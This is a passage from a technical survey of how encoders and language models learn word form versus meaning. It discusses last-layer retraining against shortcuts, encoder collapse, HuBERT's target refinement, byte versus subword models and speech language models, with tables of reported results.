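A model can also ignore useful information that its encoder represents. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a classifier on photographs of land and water birds in which the background always matched the bird. On mismatched images, the classifier was right only 38.4% of the time in the worst group. Accuracy rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so the network could recognise the birds but gave the background more weight.

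The remedy is to freeze the network, discard its last layer and train a new one on a small set of examples in which the shortcut doesn't work. The table shows accuracy on the worst group in four standard tests. The last two use BERT. In the sentence test, words like "no" and "never" are a shortcut for detecting contradictions, and in the comment test, mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are a shortcut for detecting abuse.

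| Test | Original model | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Birds and backgrounds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Hair colour and sex | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Contradictions and negation | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Abusive comments and groups mentioned | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy fell in all four tests, by 0.7 to 4.9 points, as expected when a model stops using a shortcut that usually works.

Retraining the last layer cannot recover information that the encoder has discarded, as the data-processing inequality implies. Kirichenko and colleagues used images that joined a simple handwritten digit to a harder picture, much like Shah and colleagues' pictures of digits with cars or trucks. If the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could recover the harder feature almost perfectly. If the digit always matched and the other half was a car or truck, it could not, because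 the network had no errors left to push it to learn the difference between the vehicles. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on medical data the method can improve accuracy for the worst-performing group but remains vulnerable to shortcuts.

Evidence from image classifiers also suggests that training a new last layer has less effect than training the whole network. These classifiers often rely on texture more than shape. Retraining the last layer on images with misleading textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

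To apply this to a word encoder, a developer would need pairs of words whose form and meaning disagree, such as "accept" and "except", or "big" and "large". A new last layer trained on such pairs could give less weight to spelling. The layer would help with words outside the training set only if the encoder already represented some of their meaning.

### Encoders that set their own targets

A trainable encoder has an extra way to fail if it also produces the targets it has to predict, as in latent prediction. Suppose that an input x and a later input x′ both have mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is r. The encoder multiplies each by w, and a predictor multiplies the first result by p to guess the second. The error is

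L = E(p·w·x − w·x′)² = w²(p² − 2pr + 1)

Unless the inputs are perfectly correlated, the part in brackets is above zero, so shrinking w always reduces the error. At w = 0 the error is zero, but the encoder has collapsed, meaning it gives every input the same vector.

One remedy is a stop-gradient, which treats the target w·x′ as a fixed number when the software computes the update. The changes in the two weights are then proportional to

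change in w: −p·w·(p − r)
change in p: −w²·(p − r)

and both stop when p = r. With r = 0.5 and a start at w = 1 and p = 0, p rises to 0.5 and w settles at about 1.12, so the encoder doesn't collapse. But the collapsed solution still has the lowest possible error, and some starting points lead to it. From w = 0.5 and p = 1, w shrinks to zero before p can fall to 0.5.

As a further safeguard, I-JEPA computes its targets with a running-average copy of the encoder. If the copy moves 1% of the way towards the encoder at each step, the targets hardly change when the encoder does, which makes training steadier. In principle, the outputs of the encoder and its copy can still shrink together.

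Frozen targets rule out complete collapse. If the target is always x′ itself, or the output of some other fixed encoder with variance 1, a collapsed encoder has an error of 1, while the best encoder has an error of 1 − r², or 0.75 in the example. HuBERT, for instance, uses cluster labels that stay fixed during a round of training. But training on frozen targets doesn't reward the encoder for learning anything the targets don't reflect, and HuBERT's targets mostly reflect sound.

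Contrastive losses avoid collapse by comparing each target with alternatives. If Jacobs and Kamper's contrastive model gave every word the same vector, it would assign equal probability to all 21 candidates for the true neighbour, and its loss would be ln 21, about 3.04. Any encoder that did better than chance would have a lower loss. But an encoder can avoid collapse and still learn nothing about meaning, for example by representing only the speaker's voice.

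### Speech encoders inside language models

Many speech language models use a small projector to connect a speech encoder to a language model trained on text. Their developers disagree about whether to freeze the encoder. *LLaSO* (2025) compares the two choices in a system that joins the encoder of Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, to a language model with about 3 billion weights. The researchers first trained only the projector, on transcription. They then trained the projector and the language model on 20 tasks, with the encoder either frozen or trainable.

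The system got 8% of words wrong in transcription with the encoder frozen and 14% with the encoder trainable. Answers to questions improved slightly with a trainable encoder, from 1.93 to 2.19 on a scale of 1 to 5 when the whole request was spoken, and from 2.70 to 2.98 when the instruction was spoken and the rest was text. When the instruction was text and the content was spoken, the score rose only from 2.58 to 2.61. This is weak evidence that further training helped the encoder represent meaning, because such an improvement should show most in understanding spoken content. The head-first remedy also may not protect the encoder, because the researchers had trained the projector first and the encoder still got worse at transcription, the task it was best at.

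Other comparisons favour training the encoder. Zolkepli fine-tuned Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, a speech recogniser with about 32 billion weights, on his 50 languages. Freezing its encoder raised the error rate by 0.8 points when the rest of the model was trainable, and by 1.8 points when most of the language model was frozen as well. Training more of the language model seems to make up for some of what a frozen encoder lacks. These results may differ from *LLaSO*'s because the encoder mostly hadn't learned Zolkepli's languages, which have little data, whereas Whisper already transcribes the English in *LLaSO*'s tests well.

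*Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) found that a fixed encoder did worse than one the researchers repeatedly replaced with newer versions while the language model trained. They suggest that a language model trained on one fixed encoder comes to depend on that encoder's quirks. In *Does Translation-Enhanced Speech Encoder Pre-training Affect Speech LLMs?* (2026), trainable encoders also generally did better than frozen ones. But encoders pre-trained to translate both into and out of English still did better than the others, so further training did not make up for a less suitable pre-training task.

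Developers can also freeze the language model. *MOSS-Speech* (2025) describes a system that keeps the text weights fixed while the new parts learn speech, and trains those weights only afterward. This worked substantially better than training everything from the start, and the order in which the researchers unfroze the layers made little difference. As with training the head first, the new parts are no longer random by the time the old ones start to change.

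Another option is to leave out the encoder. *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) presents a language model that takes in spectral features directly. It improved on tasks that depend on acoustic cues, such as tone of voice, while models with encoders remained better at answering spoken questions that require knowledge. An encoder can discard acoustic detail that later parts can't restore, but its pre-training apparently also provides something the language model doesn't easily learn by itself.

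### Language models built on sentence vectors

Some language models work with one vector per sentence instead of one per token, usually using a frozen encoder. *SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) builds such models on SONAR, the sentence encoder whose training losses Duquenne and colleagues compared. The model takes in the vectors of the sentences so far and predicts the vector of the next one, which SONAR's decoder turns into words.

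An earlier system of this kind, the Large Concept Model, learned by comparing the predicted vector with the correct one, for example by squared error. Dragunov and colleagues instead measure how much probability the frozen decoder gives to each correct token w_t when it starts from the predicted vector v̂:

L = −Σ log p(w_t | earlier tokens, v̂)

The gradient passes back through the frozen decoder and changes only the language model. Freezing a part keeps its weights fixed but still lets the gradient reach the parts before it. The researchers report competitive text quality for models with 39 million to 1.3 billion weights.

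This loss should help where the frozen encoder places sentences with different meanings close together, as SONAR can do with sentences that differ only in a name or number. Squared error is small when a model predicts the wrong one of two nearby vectors, but the decoder's loss rises if the prediction leads to the wrong name.

*Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) extends the encoder to many more languages, then freezes it and trains the decoder further. Apart from any effect on accuracy, freezing has a practical benefit because a search index or a language model built on sentence vectors works only as long as the encoder keeps producing the same vectors. Changing the encoder would mean recomputing the index and probably retraining the model.

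## How does the balance shift during training?

A model can represent a feature long before it relies on it. It represents the feature if a probe can detect it in the model's vectors, and relies on it if changing the feature changes the model's answers. In the most thorough experiment on this gap, language models could represent grammatical features after training on 1 million to 100 million words, but mostly kept relying on surface features until they had trained on billions.

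### Twenty ambiguous tasks

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, ran this experiment on RoBERTa, a version of BERT that learns by predicting hidden tokens. They trained twelve models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books. They also tested the public version, RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words.

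Their test set is called MSGS, short for Mixed Signals Generalization Set. It uses four linguistic features and five surface features of sentences.

| Kind | Question about the sentence |
|---|---|
| Linguistic | Does it contain an irregular past-tense verb, such as "slept"? |
| Linguistic | Does it contain an adjective? |
| Linguistic | Is it built like "Sue is eager to sleep" and unlike "Sue is likely to sleep"? |
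| Linguistic | Does the main verb end in -ing? |
| Surface | Is "the" the first word? |
| Surface | Is it longer than a set number of words? |
| Surface | Does it contain "the"? |
| Surface | Does "the" come before "a"? |
| Surface | Is it in title case, with capitals as in a headline? |

Each of the 20 tasks pairs one linguistic feature with one surface feature. The researchers fine-tuned a model to sort sentences into two classes, using examples where the two features always agree. In a simplified version, "The dog was chasing a cat" is in class 1 and "A dog chased a cat" is in class 0. A model could learn that sentences in class 1 have a main verb in -ing or that they contain "the", and either rule would fit every example. The two rules disagree on the test sentences. For example, "A dog was chasing a cat" belongs in class 1 by the first rule and class 0 by the second.

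The real sentences are harder. Those in class 0 also contain a verb ending in -ing, but in a subordinate clause, so a model can't succeed by looking for that ending. In addition, the test sentences have different structures from the training sentences.

The linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the answers that the linguistic rule would give. If both classes are equally common and the model makes equally many mistakes in each, it reduces to

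score = 2a − 1

where a is the share of answers that follow the linguistic rule. A model that always follows this rule scores 1, and one that always follows the surface rule scores −1. A model that follows the surface rule three times out of four scores −0.5.

A low score would mean little if the model couldn't detect the linguistic feature at all. Warstadt and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned every model on nine control tasks, in which only one feature varies. They discarded a model's results for any feature on which it scored below 0.7, or about 85% correct. Most models scored close to 1 on most features, but models trained on less than 100 million words did poorly on adjectives and the "eager" construction.

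### Far more data to prefer a feature than to represent it

On the ambiguous tasks, all the models trained on up to 1 billion words tended to follow the surface rules. Only RoBERTa-base often followed the linguistic rule, though it still followed the surface rule much of the time.

The researchers measured how strong these preferences were by replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 fine-tuning examples with sentences in which the two features disagree and the label follows the linguistic one. They call this inoculation. The smallest replacement was ten sentences, and even with the largest, the surface rule was still right for 99% of the examples.

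| Words in pre-training | Dose at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not fully reached at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Partly reached with no dose |

These overall patterns varied a lot between pairs of features. Most models did not rely on sentence length, even without inoculation. They relied strongly on title case, and somewhat less on the word "the" and its position. When irregular verbs competed with title case, the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed the 1% dose to use the verbs reliably, while RoBERTa-base needed only ten sentences. When "the" was the competing feature, RoBERTa-base usually used the linguistic rule without inoculation.

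The experiment varies the amount of text more than the length of training. Three of the models, trained on 1 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, had the same batch size and the same limit of 100,000 steps. The difference between them therefore probably comes from the variety of text, though training could stop early and the 1-million-word models were also smaller. RoBERTa-base differs in more ways, since its training text included news and web pages.

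All four linguistic features are grammatical, so the study bears on meaning only indirectly. The models also used subword tokens, and their shortcuts were properties of whole sentences, not of the spelling of single words. Warstadt and colleagues did try one task about word meaning, detecting whether a sentence contains a pair of opposites such as "little" and "big", but dropped it because only RoBERTa-base could solve even the unambiguous version. This suggests some facts about meaning take more training text to represent than these grammatical features do. But the task was unusually hard, because the other sentences contained synonyms or pairs like "dog" and "animal". People use opposites in much the same contexts as synonyms, so a model that learns from context will have trouble telling them apart.

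### Simple rules come first

Warstadt and colleagues compared finished models. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, followed image classifiers during training and measured how much of a network's success a simpler classifier could explain. If F is the network's answer, L is the answer of a linear classifier and Y is the correct label, their measure is

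μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

The first term is the information that the network's predictions contain about the label. The second is the information they still add once the linear classifier's predictions are known. If the two models always make the same predictions, the second term is zero and the linear classifier accounts for all the information in the first.

Two classifiers can be equally accurate even if neither explains much of the other's performance. Suppose both are right 75% of the time in a two-way choice, but their mistakes are unrelated. Each then gives 0.189 bits of information about the label, but μ is only 0.046 bits, or 24% of that amount.

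In one experiment, the network had to tell five kinds of object in small photographs from five others. When it first matched the linear classifier's accuracy, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's information about the labels, compared with 31% for a random classifier of the same accuracy. The network had many layers and could have learned something more complicated first, but most of what it had learned by then could be expressed as a weighted sum of the pixels. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar progression later in training, when they used networks of two, four and six layers to explain an 18-layer one, though the later stages overlapped more.

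The network also kept the simple rule. Even after the network had trained long enough to fit every training example, the linear classifier explained as much of the network's performance as before. Nakkiran and colleagues think this helps explain why large networks do well on new images, since simple rules often work on new data. If the simple rule is a shortcut that fails on new data, keeping it is a disadvantage.

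Theory gives one reason for the order. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, consider functions that depend on a few of d random inputs. They define a quantity called the leap, which is roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network has to combine at once before it gets any benefit from them. They conjecture that the training time grows in proportion to

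d^max(leap, 2)

ignoring slower-growing factors, and they prove a version of this for some functions and two-layer networks. With 100 inputs, a function with a leap of 3 would take about 100 times as long to learn as one with a leap of 2. Letters aren't independent random inputs, so this doesn't give a timetable for a character encoder. But it fits the earlier contrast between detecting adverbs by their endings and recognising "dog" as an animal.

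### Why some abilities seem to arrive suddenly

Abbe and colleagues also show that the network learns to use the relevant inputs one after another. In between, training stalls at saddle points, where the error is still high but small changes to the weights hardly affect it.

A model with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose its output is a·b, the correct output is 1, and both weights start at 0.01. Each weight's gradient is scaled by the other weight, so both change slowly at first. If we follow gradient descent in very small steps, the output takes 3.5 units of time to reach 10% of the correct value and only another 2.2 to reach 90%. A graph of the output stays nearly flat and then rises quickly, even though the weights follow the same rule throughout.

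The choice of score can make the jump look sharper, so that a small improvement in the underlying skill looks like a new ability. Suppose a model has to write 79 characters and gets credit only if all of them are right. If it gets each character right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it produces a perfect answer 1.7% of the time. At 99% per character, it does so 45% of the time.

### When spelling comes late

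A character encoder can detect letters almost from the start, but a subword model has to learn which letters its tokens contain. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) studied when subword models learn this. The title refers to language models' difficulty counting the letter r in "strawberry".

The researchers invented vocabularies of equal-length random strings and gave each string its own token. They trained small language models on 19 tasks, such as reversing a sentence or removing every occurrence of a letter. Seven of the tasks rearrange or replace whole words, and the other twelve require knowing the letters in them. Because a token contains no letters, the model has to infer each token's spelling from many examples.

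The models learned the word tasks fairly easily. On the letter tasks, accuracy stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly. Cosma and colleagues counted only perfect answers as correct, which exaggerates the jump, but they cite earlier work in which less strict measures started to rise at the same point.

They also tested a model with a small added network that encodes each token's letters. The table shows when each version began to succeed on the letter tasks.

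| Vocabulary | Weights in main model | Tokens only | With letters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 10 million | Not within 750,000 steps | 77,000 steps |
| 8,192 | 45 million | 180,000 steps | 53,000 steps |
| 8,192 | 150 million | 81,000 steps | 20,000 steps |
| 16,384 | 10 million | Not within 750,000 steps | 110,000 steps |
| 16,384 | 45 million | 260,000 steps | 53,000 steps |
| 16,384 | 150 million | 110,000 steps | 45,000 steps |

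Cosma and colleagues explain the delay with percolation theory, which describes how scattered links join up into a connected network. Here each link connects a token to one of its letters. Once the model has learned enough links, it can suddenly generalise to combinations it hasn't practised. The theory predicts a delay proportional to √(V·k), where V is the vocabulary size and k is the number of letters per token. Doubling the vocabulary should therefore multiply the delay by 1.41. In the table, it multiplies the delay by 1.44 for the model with 45 million weights and by 1.36 for the one with 150 million.

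These results don't necessarily conflict with the probes that detected letters in GPT-J's lookup vectors, because a probe only shows that information is readable, while Cosma and colleagues' tasks require the model to use it. Their random strings also lacked the link between spelling and use that Sato and Sasano studied. But even with sentences from Wikipedia and the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, the version of their small model without letters never learned the letter tasks.

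Subword models and character encoders both start by learning the information that their input makes easy to extract, which isn't always form. A subword model is given the identity of each word and learns its spelling late, while a character encoder is given the spelling and has to learn which strings belong together.

### The order in speech models

For speech encoders, the easy information is acoustic. Tanibata and colleagues trained probes on checkpoints of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 taken between 100 and 650,000 training steps. The table gives the best layer's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the probe's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

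| Property | After 100 steps | HuBERT at the end | wav2vec 2.0 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoneme boundaries | 0.65 to 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| High or low pitch for the speaker | About 0.74 | 0.85 to 0.86 | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| Position of stress in a word | 0.58 to 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Phoneme identity | About 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

After 100 steps an encoder is nearly untrained, so the high early scores probably come more from the input and the network's design than from learning. Phoneme identity scores also have more room to improve, because a random guess among 38 phonemes is usually wrong, while a guess between high and low pitch is right half the time. The contrast between boundaries and identities is still informative, because a sudden change in the sound is enough to suggest a boundary, whereas recognising a phoneme requires treating different sounds as the same.

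Some surface information faded as this happened. In HuBERT's middle layers, the share of pitch variation that a probe could predict fell from 0.85 to 0.78 between the two rounds of training, while phoneme identity became easier to decode. The lowest layers still represented pitch well.

*Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* extends the sequence to words and grammar. Its models were trained on 831 hours of Dutch speech. The match between their vectors and the acoustic features rose sharply in the first 10,000 steps and then levelled off. At about that point, most other kinds of linguistic structure became clearer in these models than in a baseline wav2vec 2.0 model trained on non-speech sounds. In the wav2vec 2.0 model that the paper describes most fully, parts of speech took about 25,000 steps to pass the baseline, and the grammatical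 links between words took about 50,000.

Meaning doesn't fit clearly into this order. The researchers compared the distances between spoken words with the distances between fastText vectors for the same words, and this score sometimes levelled off before the score for word form did. The models could have learned some meaning early. But the researchers timed each curve relative to its own maximum, so the score could also have levelled off early because it never had far to rise. Part of the match may come from form, since fastText vectors partly reflect spelling. A clearer test would repeat Choi and colleagues' comparison of near-homophones and synonyms at each stage of training.

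### How HuBERT improves its own targets

wav2vec 2.0 has the same kind of target throughout training, but HuBERT's developers change its targets between rounds. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, began by describing each short slice of sound with 39 acoustic features and sorting the slices into 100 clusters. They trained a model for 250,000 steps to predict the cluster labels of hidden stretches of speech. Then they took the vectors from the model's sixth layer, sorted those into 500 clusters, and trained a new model from random weights for 400,000 steps to predict the new labels.

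They measured the quality of the clusters by the share of uncertainty about the phoneme that a cluster label removes, as Pimentel and colleagues did for form and meaning. A score of 1 means the cluster label always identifies the phoneme.

| Source of the clusters | 100 clusters | 500 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic features | 0.253 | 0.287 |
| Sixth layer of the first model | 0.575 | 0.686 |

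Cluster quality more than doubled with 100 clusters in both cases, even though the first model had learned only from the poor labels. Another round helped less. In a separate comparison with 500 clusters, quality rose from 0.637 for the first model's clusters to 0.704 for the second model's.

The model can improve on its labels because it has to predict them for parts of the audio that are hidden from it. When Hsu and colleagues instead had it predict labels only for the audible parts, it could succeed by copying the clustering rule. After fine-tuning on ten hours of transcribed speech, that version got 96% of words wrong, compared with 18% for the version that predicted hidden parts. The labels can be wrong and still be useful, as long as they are consistent. Meta AI's web page *HuBERT* gives the example of an early clustering that puts the sounds "k" and "g" together.

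Two studies separate the effect of new targets from that of longer training. Tanibata and colleagues compared the models from HuBERT's first and second training rounds, each after 250,000 steps. Phoneme identity was easiest to read from layer 5 of the first model and layer 9 of the second. In *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, Huo and Dunbar (2025) also varied the loss. They trained HuBERT once with its usual loss and once with wav2vec 2.0's contrastive loss, for two rounds each, and used canonical correlation to measure what each layer represented.

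The training round mattered much more than the choice of loss, which made little difference. In first-round models, the correlation with word identity peaked at about 0.6 in layers 6 and 7 and fell almost to its starting level by the last layer. In second-round models, it peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell much less. Information about the speaker declined in the final layers. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained for 500,000 steps, as many as both rounds combined, still resembled the first-round models.

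Huo and Dunbar suggest that the middle layers learn abstractions that help with prediction, while the last layers convert these back into what the targets require. If the targets are acoustic clusters, the last layers have to return to acoustic detail. If the targets come from a middle layer, the last layers can stay more abstract, and a further round of clustering can build on that abstraction. In their third round, the correlation with words rose again, but the correlation with phonemes did not.

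However, a model can identify words without capturing their meaning. In the final layers of the Dutch second-round HuBERT, information about meaning and grammar declined, while information about phonemes, syllables and word forms remained. The new targets seem to shift HuBERT from encoding raw sound towards encoding words as units of sound. The published HuBERT models that Choi and colleagues tested were also trained on refined targets, and they still grouped words by sound.

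### When longer training helps

We can compare longer training with better targets using Hsu and colleagues' transcription results. The table's total includes the steps used to train the earlier models that supplied the clusters.

| Targets | Steps for this model | Total steps | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 acoustic clusters | 100,000 | 100,000 | 17.9% |
| 100 acoustic clusters | 400,000 | 400,000 | 12.3% |
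| 100 acoustic clusters | 800,000 | 800,000 | 11.7% |
| 500 clusters from the first model | 100,000 | 350,000 | 11.9% |
| 500 clusters from the second model | 100,000 | 750,000 | 10.8% |

Longer training on the original targets helped a lot, and most of the gain came early. Refining the targets was better by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points for a similar total number of steps, a much smaller advantage than the difference in cluster quality suggests. One likely reason is that fine-tuning changes the upper layers, so it can repair some of the damage from poor targets. The advantage should matter more to a developer who freezes the encoder and uses its last layer.

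These gains in transcription aren't evidence that the models capture meaning. In the Dutch study, doubling the training from 100,000 to 200,000 steps barely changed most scores, including the match with text vectors. Only the score for grammatical links improved in all the models tested. Such links depend on several words at once, and the researchers suspect that later training mainly improves how the models combine information across words.

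More training can reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut still causes errors in training. In the earlier linear example, the strong feature lost its influence only when it was sometimes wrong. A nonlinear network may stop learning the better feature even sooner because of gradient starvation. Training also can't extract information that the input lacks, which is why Chen's version of Speech2Vec still grouped words by sound after 500 passes through the data.

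Pre-training on billions of words probably exposes a language model to many cases in which a surface rule makes the wrong prediction, but Warstadt and colleagues' ambiguous fine-tuning examples include no such cases. In their pilot tests, longer fine-tuning was no more effective, but ten unambiguous sentences out of 10,000 were enough to make RoBERTa-base classify sentences by irregular verbs instead of title case.

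## Does a form-based encoder limit the system built on it?

A system built on a form-based encoder can still learn meaning, because later layers can work out what words mean from their form and context. But the encoder can make that learning much less efficient. Language models that take in letters or phonemes perform almost as well as models that take in subword tokens. Models that take in the output of speech encoders perform much worse, mainly, it seems, because the same word produces a different sequence of tokens each time someone says it.

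### Why later layers can make up for it

Readers also get meaning from form. The similar spelling of "dog" and "dig" causes them no trouble, because they know what each word means and can use context from the rest of the sentence.

There is a theoretical reason too. A computer can convert a text from subword tokens to letters and back without losing anything, so both versions contain the same information. If T is the text as tokens and L is the same text as letters, then

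H(L) = H(T)

where H is entropy, here the lowest average error any model could reach in predicting the whole text. Wang and colleagues, whose byte model seemed to gather letters into word-like chunks, state this as a proposition. An ideal model would therefore predict text equally well from either input. Real models may not, because their size, data and computing power are limited.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* shows that the form of the input can matter little in practice. It tests several variations of its method, which adds spelling to each token's lookup row, on a model with about 900 million weights. The table gives the test loss, the average error in predicting the next token.

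| What determines a token's input vector | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Its own row (ordinary model) | 2.912 |
| Its own row and its spelling | 2.897 |
| Its own row and its letters in no particular order | 2.899 |
| Its own row and its first letter | 2.907 |
| Its own row and the spelling of a random other token | 2.901 |
| Its spelling alone | 2.915 |

In the last version, tokens with similar spellings start out with similar vectors, as in a character encoder. This model performed almost as well as the ordinary one, with 154 million fewer weights. Its output layer still had a separate row for each token, so the result is consistent with Jozefowicz and colleagues' finding that using vectors built from characters at the input does not hurt performance.

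Adding spelling to the ordinary rows improved the model by about as much as 8% more compute and data would have. The benefit held for models with 40 million to 800 million weights, and it didn't shrink when the researchers trained a smaller model on ten times as much text. Accuracy at counting letters rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, and most general benchmarks improved slightly. However, most of the gain in test loss didn't depend on the spelling being correct. When each token got the spelling of another token chosen at random, the loss still fell by 0.011, compared with 0.015 for the correct spelling. The researchers call this surprising and don't explain it. Correct spelling accounts for only the remaining 0.004, a small enough effect that the experiment would be worth repeating.

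### What letters cost at equal compute

A subword token covers about four bytes, so a byte model has to process about four times as many vectors for the same text. Wang and colleagues found that byte models made better predictions than subword models with the same number of weights, but subword models were always better when both used the same amount of computation in training.

This suggests that byte models do well for their size because they do more computation per word. In a test of this, passing the text through the subword models' layers four times, with the same weights each time, closed most of the gap in prediction error. The subword models then answered questions better than the ordinary byte models. The byte models also had advantages that the subword models lacked, including a method that trains on groups of four bytes at first. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect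 of using letters, but if anything it should favour the byte models.

Some newer designs try to avoid the extra computation that long sequences require. In the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), a few layers combine bytes into chunks of varying length, often called patches. The largest part of the model processes one vector per patch, and a few final layers turn the patches back into bytes. H-Net also groups bytes into chunks inside the model. The BLT paper's subtitle is "Patches Scale Better Than Tokens", but Wang and colleagues point out that such designs often need special training methods, which makes it unclear where the gains come from. *Bolmo* (2025) notes that patches also let the model use different amounts of computation on different stretches of text.

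*Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) compared a byte model that used fixed-length patches with a closely matched subword model. Both had about 350 million weights and were trained on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order, and their training compute differed by only about 2%. The byte model was better at manipulating letters after equal fine-tuning. The subword model was better at recalling facts and on two multiple-choice tests, and the two tied on the other tests. At this size, then, a byte model still acquires knowledge of the world, but slightly less than a subword model does.

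*Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) tested why subword models do better than byte models by giving byte models the benefits of subword tokens one at a time. The biggest disadvantage of byte models is usually that they process less text with the same computation. Telling them where subwords begin and end also helped, probably because stems and affixes often begin and end in the same places. Predicting whole subwords made the byte model worse, so that can't explain the advantage of subword models.

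According to *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026), byte models that predict text from left to right largely make up for the extra compute they need as they grow. This is more optimistic than Wang and colleagues' result, though both could be right if the gap narrows without closing. Byte models trained by masked diffusion, which fill in hidden symbols scattered through a text, remained clearly worse than subword models even at equal compute. The paper suggests that the hidden symbols break up the strings the model needs to recognise words. A later layer can work out meaning from letters only if enough of the letters are present.

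### Six versions of the same speech

Speech differs from text in several ways at once. Its tokens represent sound, its sequences are much longer, and no two recordings of a word are identical. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Speech Language Models Fail to Generate Semantically Coherent Outputs?*, separated these differences by changing text into speech step by step. (They are a different group from the one that studied byte models.)

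They trained six language models from scratch on about 50,000 hours of audiobooks. Each model had 22 layers and 1.1 billion weights, and training continued until the error on held-out data stopped falling. The models differed in the form in which they received the audiobooks:

- subword tokens, from a vocabulary of 2,048
- single letters and punctuation marks
- phones, which are individual speech sounds, of about 80 types
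- phones merged into 2,048 larger units, in the way a tokenizer merges letters
- phones repeated according to how long they last, at 50 tokens per second
- HuBERT tokens, which are the cluster labels of HuBERT-Large's vectors, also at 50 per second and with 2,048 types

Three of the tests check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct item in a pair, so guessing gives 50%. The word test, sWUGGY, pairs a real word with an invented one, like "brick" and "blick". The grammar test, sBLIMP, uses pairs like "the dog sleeps" and "the dogs sleeps". The story test, Topic-StoryCloze, pairs the right ending of a short story with an ending from another story. In a fourth test, the models continued 20 prompts, and a text model was used to measure the perplexity of the continuations.

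| Input | Tokens per second | Word test | Grammar test | Story test | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword tokens | 4.5 | 85.1% | 74.9% | 73.6% | 51 |
| Merged phones | 4.0 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 70.9% | 59 |
| Letters | 14.5 | 85.6% | 73.3% | 66.0% | 55 |
| Phones | 10.0 | 85.8% | 74.5% | 66.6% | 69 |
| Repeated phones | 50 | 85.5% | 66.2% | 58.3% | 130 |
| HuBERT tokens | 50 | 50.8% | 57.3% | 52.9% | 313 |

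Replacing text with sound made little difference. Scores on the story test rose from 66.0% to 66.6% for single units and fell from 73.6% to 70.9% for merged ones. Merging had a larger effect, adding 7.6 points for letters and 4.3 for phones. Perplexity rose when the input changed from text to phones, but part of the increase may come from transcription errors, because a speech recogniser had to transcribe the continuations from every version except text.

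Repeating the phones left the word score unchanged but lowered the grammar and story scores by 8.3 points each. Using HuBERT tokens then lowered the word score almost to the level of guessing. The story score fell by only another 5.4 points, but it was already down to 58.3%, so it could not fall much further before it reached the level of guessing.

A model can pass the word test by learning which strings of sounds occur in English, without learning what any word means. HuBERT captures sound more than meaning, but that can't explain the score of 50.8%, because phones contain no more information about meaning than HuBERT tokens do, and the model that used phones scored over 85%.

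A more likely explanation is that HuBERT tokens are inconsistent. Suppose someone takes 0.3 seconds to say "dog", which is 15 tokens at 50 per second. As plain phones, the word is always the same three tokens. If each sound's token instead repeats for as long as the sound lasts, there are 91 ways to divide the 15 tokens among the three sounds. If each token can also come from either of two clusters, depending on the voice and the neighbouring sounds, each of the 91 strings has 2¹⁵ versions, or almost 3 million strings in total. Real speech varies less freely than this, but a model would still have great difficulty memorising "dog" as a string.

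Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to features such as prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech), accent and voice, but their experiment can't distinguish the effects of these features from those of clustering errors. The phones also had an unfair advantage, because the researchers obtained them by aligning the recordings with their transcripts. A word's phones are therefore about as consistent as its spelling, a consistency that no encoder working from audio alone can achieve.

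The experiment also shows that a model's input units affect how many layers it needs to recognise words. The researchers applied each model's output layer to its earlier layers to see where it could first tell real words from invented ones. Models with merged units did this earliest, followed by those with single letters or phones, and the model with repeated phones needed the most layers. All the models ended up with about the same score on the word test, but those that needed more layers to recognise words had fewer left for grammar and meaning.

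### Is a score of 50.8% typical?

Other speech models do much better on the word test. The closest comparison is in *SyllableLM* (2024), which also trained language models on phones and on tokens from a version of HuBERT, using the same audiobook collection. Its models had only 90 million weights.

| Study | Input | Word test | Grammar test | Story test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Phones | 85.8% | 74.5% | 66.6% |
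| Wang and colleagues | HuBERT tokens | 50.8% | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| *SyllableLM* | Phones | 81.4% | 68.8% | 80.6% |
| *SyllableLM* | HuBERT tokens | 69.7% | 55.5% | 69.0% |

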